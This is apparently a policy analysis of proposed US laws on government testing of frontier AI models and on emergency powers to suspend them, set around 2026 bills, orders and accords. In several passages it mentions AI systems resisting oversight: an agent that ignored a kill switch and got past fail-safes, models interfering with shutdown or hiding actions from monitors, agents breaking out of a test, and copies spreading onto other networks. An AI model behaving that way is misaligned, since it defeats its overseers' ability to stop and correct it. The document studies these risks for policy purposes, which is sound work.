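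The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The order also provides no new money. The order directed the Treasury to help set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one in its 2027 budget.

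Outsiders can't easily judge how well the program works. The administration finalized its rules by early August, but an official gave no details about them, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The rules were still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor a developer has to release test results or disclose that a test took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

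Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well on known questions, and an attacker could learn what the government considers most dangerous. But the government could still publish how long a review takes, who may use the model during it and what happens when testers find a problem. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objects more generally to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

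The September accord deals more with companies' own controls than with government testing. Trump signed the one-page document on September 29 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside evaluator to check it again, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems found. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and names no evaluators. The accord also doesn't choose a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

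Even so, the accord may have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised outside audits but never arranged one would be an obvious target. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported that the accord anticipates its measures might become law. A company that signed it would find it awkward to argue later that outside evaluation was unworkable.

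On October 4, Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's research chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). None of them runs CAISI or the NSA's benchmark program. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, so the report is due around February 1, 2027.

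The Super Intelligence Force will also look at how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The force can recommend a testing law but can't give anyone the right to access a model. The American AI Security Act would write part of the NSA's role into law.

### Three statutory designs

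| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Chartered CAISI | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The Energy Department | CAISI | A licensed private evaluator that the developer hires |
| Which developers | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Those that agree, unless Congress adds a duty | Only "very large" frontier developers |
| Penalty for refusing access | At least $1 million a day | None | Up to $1 million a day |
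| Effect of a bad result on release | None directly | None directly | None directly, unless it leads to an emergency order |

As the last row shows, a power to test is not a power to stop a release.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The program would test whether a model could become a weapon, escape control or threaten critical infrastructure.

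Every developer above the 10^26 threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training. The bill has no revenue or spending test, so it would also cover a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales. The FRONTIER Act would not require such a laboratory to hire an evaluator.

The bill bars developers from releasing a model unless they comply with these duties, but the model doesn't have to pass the tests. A developer that joined the program and gave the department everything it asked for could release a model that had done alarmingly badly. People sometimes describe this as a licensing system, but in nuclear power, a company can't operate a reactor until the regulator has approved it.

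Supporters could answer that the bill is meant as a first step. The Energy Department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also tells the department to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The department would only study the idea, but opponents could easily use the provision to portray a testing bill as a government takeover.

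Requiring developers to hand over weights also creates a security risk, because a government store of every leading model's weights would tempt foreign spies even more than a file of incident reports. Some tests do require complete access, such as those that examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception. The bill would be safer if it let the department inspect weights on the developer's own computers and allowed copying only when testers explained in writing why they needed it.

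### A charter and a budget for CAISI

Congress could instead give CAISI, the existing center, a charter that defines its mission and prevents a future commerce secretary from abolishing it by memo. Congress could also give the director a fixed term, so that a president would need a reason to fire them. That might not have saved Burns, since presidents have lately been removing officials protected by statute, but it would have made him harder to push out.

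A charter alone would not get testers access to a model. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger "CAISI+" but suggests that the White House first study whether the government needs the power to compel access, rather than asking Congress for it right away. The case for waiting has weakened since the memo, which uses funding figures from mid-2025, because one administration has both run a voluntary program and suspended two models from a company that took part in it.

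CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year. The federation estimates that its enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, or $356 million to $740 million over three years. The June draft would have authorized $300 million over the same period, less than even the low estimate. The gap might be smaller at first, because the center could use classified computing facilities at the Energy Department's laboratories while it built its own.

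Security is the main difficulty in setting up the center. The memo cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. But the center would have to protect those chips against attack by a foreign government, partly by keeping them off outside networks. The federation warns that existing data centers can't provide that protection, and that building it takes a long time. Without that protection, the center couldn't safely hold a model's weights, whatever powers Congress gave it.

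An authorization also only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and the appropriations committees then decide each year how much to provide. The federation suggests a multiyear appropriation and an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) after three years. The sums are small for both the federal government and the industry. The FRONTIER Act's "very large" tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending in three years, more than 13 times the high estimate.

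The FRONTIER Act authorizes no appropriation. It lets the new under secretary for AI security charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of running the register. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on risk frameworks, evaluators and model changes, and to set up the system for incident reports. Developers would pay their evaluators, which keeps costs to taxpayers low, but the government would still need staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Unless appropriators found money elsewhere, the office would be underfunded for this work.

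### Licensed evaluators, step by step

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the job of assessing AI models to independent verification organizations (IVOs). To get a license, an applicant must submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. The under secretary can license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. This is a demanding standard for a science as young as AI evaluation, and a cautious official could struggle to license anyone.

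The difficulty matters because a developer doesn't have to hire an evaluator until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one able to take on work. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first license followed at once, developers could wait about 18 months after enactment to hire an evaluator, and the first report could come six months after that. If the under secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. A president who disliked the program could stall it without a repeal, since the secretary of commerce appoints the under secretary and the bill does not provide for a Senate vote.

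Under the program, a developer would have to give an evaluator prompt access to any unredacted records, systems and staff the evaluator reasonably needs, for example to assess whether the developer's controls would stop a new model from helping someone make a pathogen. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information, and the evaluator would have to describe in its report any restriction that limited its work. The access clause probably covers model weights and versions of the model without safeguards, but it doesn't list either. Congress should add both explicitly, because CAISI often uses versions without safeguards.

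The evaluator decides how often to report, as long as it does so at least every six months. It sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, and its lead assessor certifies that the report leaves out nothing material. Suppose the report finds that the model's filters miss a quarter of dangerous biology questions, and recommends replacing them. Several deadlines then apply:

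- Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer must tell the evaluator in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation.
- Within seven days of getting that response, the evaluator must give the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must file a post-assessment report with the under secretary that summarizes the main findings and includes the evaluator's opinion. By the same date, it must publish a redacted copy of the original report and a summary.

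The developer could write on day 14 that it intends to keep the old filters. The evaluator would presumably call that inadequate, and the developer would file the opinion on day 30, having met every deadline. The bill fines developers that deny access, miss a filing or misrepresent the facts, but not those that reject a recommendation. One clause tells the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears in a list of rules for overseeing evaluators, so it probably does not let the under secretary make a developer fix a model.

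The public might not learn of the disagreement either, because the developer must publish the assessment report but not the evaluator's later opinion of the developer's response.

The developer would still run a risk by ignoring the report. If the model later helped someone make a pathogen, the victims' lawyers would want the report as evidence that the company knew its filters were weak, and the bill doesn't keep such documents out of court. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the assessment reports. For a company with a lot to lose in a lawsuit, this legal risk may be a stronger reason to comply than a fine.

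If the danger changed between reports, the evaluator would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer's response and the new opinion would have to reach the under secretary within 21 days after the developer received that report. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. The bill gives officials few powers to act when a report is unsatisfactory but a catastrophe is not imminent. Congress could let the under secretary order a developer to carry out a specific recommendation well before the risk became imminent, and give the developer a right to appeal.

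### What counts as acceptable?

The evaluator has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the evaluator estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model will contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths. The developer could argue that the model will save far more lives than that by speeding up drug research, and might well be right under the bill's test. Many people would still want the developer to reduce the risk first, especially if a better filter cost little.

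The bill leaves this judgment to a private organization, although the question is as much political as technical. The under secretary can set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to require every safeguard whose cost is reasonable compared with the harm it would prevent. Congress would do better to put that requirement in the definition, because a regulation is easier to change than a statute.

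### The evaluators' immunity from lawsuits

The bill protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Without this protection, an evaluator might charge a few million dollars for an assessment and then face claims for billions if the model caused a disaster. Few organizations would take that risk, and insurers might refuse to cover it.

It borrows this protection from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, which shields makers and distributors of vaccines and similar products during public health emergencies. A person harmed by an AI model could sue the evaluator only for "willful misconduct", as the PREP Act defines it. She would have to prove that the evaluator acted:

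- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification; and
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

She would need to prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. She also couldn't demand the evaluator's internal documents until the evaluator had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the judge had ruled on that request. Proving carelessness or even recklessness would not be enough. An evaluator that skipped half its planned tests because it was short-staffed would probably be safe from a lawsuit, though it could lose its license.

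The exception covers only death and serious physical injury. A power company that lost $2 billion of equipment in a cyberattack could not sue an evaluator, even one that had deliberately lied about the model. The bill forbids evaluators from knowingly misrepresenting facts but sets no fine for doing so. The government could revoke the evaluator's license, and prosecutors could use the general law against lying to a federal agency.

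The FRONTIER Act also leaves out two parts of the 2005 PREP Act. Under the PREP Act, immunity depends on a declaration by the health secretary that defines the emergency, the products and the period it covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI evaluator would get immunity automatically with its license. The PREP Act also set up a federal fund that compensates some people seriously injured by covered products. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund, although victims could still sue the developer, which the immunity does not protect.

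Congress could solve the insurance problem with less immunity by requiring evaluators to carry a set amount of insurance, limiting their liability to that amount, and letting victims sue for gross negligence. An evaluator would then have something to lose if it did the work badly, but a single disaster could not bankrupt every firm in the field. Defenders of the broader immunity could object, with some justification, that juries find it hard to distinguish a bad assessment from an honest one that turned out to be wrong, but courts already make that distinction for doctors and accountants.

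### Who would do the testing?

The federation's plan calls for 80 to 150 technical staff. Federal salaries are far below what developers pay, so the plan proposes special hiring rules and higher pay scales. Private evaluators could offer higher salaries because developers would pay for their assessments. They could also subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, such as a small group of virologists, who would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

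Private evaluators would have more trouble with tests that require classified information. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which of its answers are right, and that information is classified. The government has people with this knowledge, but the FRONTIER Act provides no security clearances for evaluators. Congress could have CAISI or the Energy Department run these tests and tell the evaluator whether the model passed, without revealing the questions. To test an uncooperative developer's model, the government would need its own right of access, which the FRONTIER Act does not give it.

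Developers choose and pay their evaluators, which creates the clearest conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid credit rating agencies in the same way, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. The conflict could be worse in AI because few companies would fall in the top tier. An evaluator with three clients might lose a third of its income by giving one of them a failing result.

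Under the bill, an evaluator loses its license if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This should discourage leniency, though it may also lead evaluators to make excessive recommendations to protect themselves. The bill would leave payment rules mostly to the under secretary. It does ban payments that depend on the result of the separate annual compliance audit, and Congress could easily apply the same ban to IVO assessments.

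Assigning evaluators to developers would go further. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would match auditors with audits. Developers would still pay, but evaluators could no longer win business by being lenient. The bill would have GAO monitor these conflicts through an annual report on the evaluator market, but the first report is due a year after enactment, quite possibly before any evaluator has completed an assessment.

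Government testers also have conflicts of interest. The NSA defends American computer networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is good at finding software flaws is both dangerous and useful to it. The June order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public can't see those limits. A statute could bar agencies from using test access for their own operations. It could also bar an agency from taking part in tests of a developer's models during a contract dispute with that developer, which would have helped Anthropic in 2026.

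These problems make a mixed system more attractive than any single design. Private evaluators are better placed to judge whether a company keeps following its own procedures, and government testers to measure the most dangerous abilities. The two would also partly check each other, since a developer would have trouble explaining why its own evaluator found nothing if CAISI had found a serious flaw.

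### When the release date comes before the results

Under the June order, testers get at most 30 days before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, and the developer can go ahead even if testing isn't finished. The FRONTIER Act bill sets a separate schedule for assessments and doesn't require one before each release, so a developer could release two models between one six-monthly report and the next. The under secretary could order an extra assessment of a significantly changed model, but the developer would not have to wait for the result.

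Congress could base testing deadlines on merger law. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies must wait 30 days after supplying it. Officials who want to stop the merger then generally have to go to court. A similar law for AI could give CAISI 30 days to test a new frontier model, with one 30-day extension if it explained in writing what it still needed to find out. The developer could then release the model unless the government had used a separate power to suspend it.

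Developers would object that even a month's delay would hurt them when a rival may release a better model the following week. They would also worry that officials might use the extension as leverage, as some felt the White House did when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A firm end date would reduce this risk, and testing could start before training finished to shorten the delay.

Waiting periods before release do not address the risks of an unreleased model that its developer is already using internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than the June order because its evaluators would also assess internal use. Congress could also start the 30-day period when a developer first gives a new model access to its own systems, instead of when it schedules a release.

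Testing can also miss problems even when it finishes on time, as may have happened with Fable 5. Any testing law would therefore have to let evaluators test a model again after its release.

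## Proposed powers to suspend a dangerous model

If an evaluator retests a popular model and finds that it can now help an amateur make a pathogen, the evaluator can report the danger, but taking the model off the market requires a separate power. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give that power to the secretary of commerce. Of two rival proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security act once an incident has occurred, and a draft bill from Anthropic would require the government to persuade a judge first.

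### How the secretary would issue an order

Under the U.S. House bill, the secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but would not need the under secretary's agreement. A narrow order could cut off certain users, forbid certain uses, or apply only until the developer installed a specified safeguard. After a jailbreak like the one in June, for example, the secretary could bar the use of Fable for security-related coding and leave it available for everything else.

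She would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. She must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for a warning, she may skip it, but she must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward. The order takes effect as soon as she serves it. It must describe what the developer is doing that creates the risk, what has to stop and by when, and what would get the order lifted.

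A final order requires a full written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published test methods that bear on the question, she must apply them and attach the results. This gives her a reason not to publish any, since without published methods she never has to do this assessment. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

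Several provisions are meant to prevent evasion. Unless the secretary chooses otherwise, an order covers any version of the model that the developer makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it. It also covers later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. Developers often train new models this way, so suspending one model might also delay the next one. An order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it, such as a cloud provider that keeps the model running.

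### A worked timeline

Suppose an evaluator concludes on day 0 that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The evaluator has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary and does so on day 3. The secretary serves a provisional order the same day.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator reaches its conclusion |
| 3 | The evaluator refers the matter; the secretary serves a provisional order |
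| 6 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy of the order |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 43 | Deadline for the secretary's ruling, if the request came on day 13 |
| 48 | The provisional order reaches its 45-day limit; the secretary replaces it with a final order |
| 138 | The final order reaches its 90-day limit, unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary can issue a valid final order only while the provisional order is in force. Signing the final order a day before the provisional order expires would avoid a dispute about the exact hour of expiry.

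The dates can also change. If the developer doesn't request a hearing, the secretary can issue the final order on day 14, and it would run to day 104. If the developer requests a hearing immediately and the secretary rules on day 20, the provisional order lapses seven days later, on day 27, so she would have to issue the final order by then.

Under this schedule, a suspension could end because the secretary took too long to rule. Suppose the developer requests a hearing on day 13 and the secretary, who has a lot of technical evidence to review, still hasn't ruled by day 48. The provisional order lapses. She can't issue a final order, because no provisional order is in force, and she can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have changed materially. The developer could then put the model back into service even though nobody had found it safe. To prevent this, Congress could let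 a judge extend the provisional order once, for a week or two, if the secretary showed good reason for the delay.

The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. She must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the imminent risk has passed. The developer can ask her to lift it at any time, and she has 14 days to answer.

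### The hearing and the courts

The hearing takes place before the secretary or an officer she chooses, so the person who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. She must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill doesn't define. She must also give the developer all the information she relied on. The hearing provision makes no exception for classified material, which could make intelligence agencies reluctant to share what they know with her.

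No court can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except to hear claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether this exception covers a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech.

If a provisional order ends without a final order, a court may never decide whether the secretary followed the statute. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks. Under this bill, a secretary could impose a similar suspension and withdraw it before the developer had any right to challenge her evidence in court. Letting courts review provisional orders after they end would solve this problem without delaying the response to an emergency.

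After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge reviews whether the secretary acted lawfully and gave a reasoned explanation of the evidence, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. Either side can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

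Congress would learn of each order within three days, and of its end within seven. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so a popular model could be unavailable for six weeks without an official explanation.

### What defiance would cost

The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. A developer that ignored an order for ten days would owe up to $100 million for a single continuing violation. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day, so the fine would equal a little over two hours of its revenue. A company that barely met the top tier's revenue test of $5 billion over three years would average about $4.6 million a day, and the same fine would equal about three weeks of its revenue.

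The criminal penalty would therefore be a greater threat to the richest developers than the civil fine. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or willfully directed someone else to, would face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could also get an injunction without proving that the violation would cause irreparable harm, and a company that disobeyed the injunction would be in contempt of court. Tying the civil fine to a percentage of revenue would help it deter large companies without ruining small ones.

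### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law requires AI developers to be able to turn off their models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut down the whole system.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch, got past several fail-safes and kept running until people intervened manually. One supporter, Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, also argues that developers who can reliably stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

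The bill also creates an emergency power. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA (the department's cybersecurity agency), could order a company to slow down, restrict or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to save the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and a request left unanswered after five days would be automatically denied. It could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

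A covered incident can occur without injury, such as when a model interferes with a shutdown command or hides its actions from a monitoring system. For incidents defined by harm, the threshold is 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct the developer or operator didn't intend, far below the FRONTIER Act's figures. DHS could therefore act sooner on a model that misbehaves openly than the Commerce Department could under the FRONTIER Act.

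DHS would probably have to wait longer to act on a model that a criminal misuses, because a filter's failure to block instructions for making a pathogen is not an incident until something else happens. The bill's text doesn't fit either the June suspension or the Hugging Face breach well, though Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both. In June, officials knew of a jailbreak but no attack. The breach began in a test, so the bill's exclusion for structured testing might have kept the emergency power from applying, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes. DHS could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents have broken out of it, but Congress shouldn't leave lawyers to argue that point during an attack.

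Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, and unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill doesn't require an order to be lifted when the danger passes. Its maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Lieu plans to push the bill in the new Congress. Combining the FRONTIER Act's time limits with the Kill Switch Act's duties to keep a working off switch and preserve evidence would strengthen either bill.

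### Anthropic's draft bill

Under the draft bill that Anthropic was showing members of Congress by October 2026, Commerce Department officials would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, even if they had concluded that it posed an imminent risk (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). No agency, including Commerce, could suspend a model on its own.

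Anthropic's draft uses roughly the same harm figures as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer kinds of danger. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If those reports are complete, the draft would not cover a model that gave a terrorist group a workable recipe for nerve gas.

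| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a suspension | The secretary of commerce | The secretary of homeland security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must show | An imminent catastrophic risk | That a covered incident has occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind |
| Which developers | Any that trains a frontier model | Those that offer a system to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Under the framework behind the draft, those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
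| When a judge gets involved | After a final order | After the order, if the company asks | Before any suspension |

The figures in the third row of the last column come from Baker Botts. An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the company's draft law would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" of the most powerful models (Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026)). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

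### Should a judge have to approve first?

Anthropic, whose models were suspended in June, has an obvious interest in making suspension harder, but that suspension is also the best argument for its position. The secretary who ordered it served an administration that had been in a public dispute with the company for months. A judge would have asked for the evidence before millions of people lost access. If the judge had agreed with the government, the charge of retaliation would have been much harder to sustain.

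Court approval need not take long, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in an emergency, without hearing from the other side. These orders normally last up to 14 days, which leaves time for a proper hearing. Applying to a court would also force officials to specify the harm they fear and the restriction that would prevent it. A judge might have noticed that an order aimed at foreigners would also cut off every American user.

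Requiring a judge's approval first could be too slow, because an AI agent can attack thousands of computers while a government lawyer is still drafting the application. Few judges could tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one without expert help, and in the first hours the only experts available may work for the government or the developer. A judge who hears only the government's evidence on a question of national security is likely to defer to it, so the check could be weaker than it looks. If the judge wrongly refuses, people may die because of a decision by someone who isn't responsible for public safety and whom voters can't remove.

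Congress could base a compromise on surveillance law. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorize emergency surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. An AI statute could similarly let the secretary suspend a model on her own authority for seven days. The order would then lapse unless a judge extended it. The government could still act within minutes, and the developer would get a neutral hearing in the second week instead of waiting up to seven weeks. Judges in surveillance cases already handle classified evidence, so secrecy would not be a new obstacle. This seems better than either bill's approach, though it would leave the secretary very little time to gather technical evidence.

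### Does "imminent" come too late?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which has two plausible readings. Read literally, a catastrophic risk is "present" if the danger exists today, even if the harm itself, such as an attack, is a year away. The secretary could then act whenever a widely used model had badly broken filters.

A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and that the harm itself has to be close. Courts sometimes narrow a broad definition in light of the ordinary meaning of the word it defines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a woman who spread irritating chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them had not used a chemical weapon, although the statute's definition seemed to cover what she did. A cautious secretary would probably want evidence of a specific,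 approaching harm.

That reading could make the power nearly useless against a biological attack. Testers might find a broken filter in a model in February. A group might then get what it needs from the model in March, grow a pathogen over the summer and release it in October. By the time officials could show that harm was close, the group would have saved the model's answers, and suspending the model would not get them back. The best time to suspend it would be February, even though nobody would know of a plot yet.

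Some proposals avoid the problem by acting before release:

- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make deployment conditional on taking part in government testing (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).
- Rep. Pramila Jayapal's charter framework, not yet a bill, would require federal approval before a company released a high-risk system (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).
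- The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public.

People who favor a strict imminence test worry that officials would abuse a looser one. Almost any powerful model could eventually contribute to a catastrophe, so a secretary allowed to act on distant risks could suspend almost any powerful model she disliked. They also argue that predictions about next year are less reliable than evidence about this week, and that a suspension harms users who rely on the model, such as a hospital that uses it for scheduling.

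Both sides have valid concerns, and Congress could address many of them by defining imminence in terms of the time left to act. The secretary could issue an order if a catastrophe was likely enough to justify it and waiting for ordinary remedies would probably mean losing the last good chance to prevent it. The broken filter would justify an order if the developer refused to fix it and people were already using the model to ask about pathogens. A vague worry about next year's models would not be enough, because there would be time to test them. Officials would still have to judge probabilities, but they would have to explain why a slower remedy wouldn't work.

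Congress could also set a lower standard for milder measures. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary choose a partial restriction but requires an imminent catastrophic risk for any order. A 30-day order requiring a developer to verify the identity of users who ask advanced virology questions is far less drastic than shutting down its model, and could reasonably require less proof.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" in the planned SAFE AI Act to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" could be even stricter than "imminent" unless the bill defines it broadly. The announcement promises due process but doesn't say who would issue an order or how long it could last. Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's redraft would also let the government block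 dangerous models. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

### After someone has copied the weights

Like an export order, a suspension can stop a service but can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Section 8 binds only the developer and those who knowingly act together with it, so it wouldn't cover someone in another country who has downloaded the model but has no connection to the developer.

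If someone steals a model, suspending the developer's service won't stop the thief from using it. Suspension might even help the thief, because security teams would lose a model they could use to find flaws before the thief does. The government would usually do better to leave the service running for defenders and concentrate on warning likely targets.

For open-weight models, then, the government has to act before release. Section 8 would allow an order that blocked only the release of weights, but the risk would have to be imminent. That requirement is wrong for releases of weights because they can't be reversed. Congress could instead let the secretary delay a release for up to 45 days if testing showed a serious risk, whether or not harm was imminent. Developers of open models would object that the delay falls hardest on them. Open models do have real benefits, including letting independent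 researchers study them closely, but a short delay with a fixed limit would preserve most of those benefits.

### Reaching a model inside the company

An order suspending a model's internal use could require the company to stop an agent's tasks, revoke its passwords and disconnect its computers from the internet. It could also allow a small team to keep studying the model in isolation, because a complete shutdown might prevent the company from learning what went wrong.

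Officials would have trouble checking that the company had obeyed. Customers notice when a public service goes down, but nobody outside the company can see whether an internal training run has stopped. Without the power to inspect, the Commerce Department would depend on the company's own account, on employees willing to speak up, and on the licensed evaluator if the company had one.

The Kill Switch Act would let CISA inspect sites and issue subpoenas. But the bill applies only to companies that offer a system to outsiders, so a laboratory that has not yet sold anything could run a dangerous model without being able to shut it off. The text is unclear about the unreleased systems of companies that do sell access, though a court might read the bill to cover them. The simplest solution is to require every developer covered by the FRONTIER Act to maintain an off switch for every frontier model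 it runs, test the switch regularly and report the results.

A working shutdown switch wouldn't be enough if an agent had already copied itself onto other companies' computers. The developer might know how to recognize the copies, but an order against the developer wouldn't give it the right to enter those companies' networks and remove them.

### Can the Commerce Department judge the evidence in time?

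The power to suspend a model depends on someone bringing the secretary good evidence quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, only licensed evaluators must refer an imminent risk to her, and only the largest developers must have a licensed evaluator. The 72-hour deadline for a referral starts when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, not when it first sees a warning sign, so an evaluator could spend three weeks confirming an alarming result and still meet the deadline. The secretary doesn't have to act on a referral or answer it.

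The secretary would then have to decide whether a technical result meant that more than 50 people might die. The experts she would need are spread across CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories, but the bill requires her to consult only the under secretary. An inexperienced secretary could easily defer to whichever company executive explained the problem most confidently.

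The provisional order is useful because it lets her act on incomplete evidence and check it over the following weeks. CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards seem to have provided that kind of check in June. But acting first does little harm only if mistakes are easy to undo. A three-day restriction on one feature does little damage if it proves unnecessary, but a developer could permanently lose customers to its rivals over an unnecessary 45-day shutdown.

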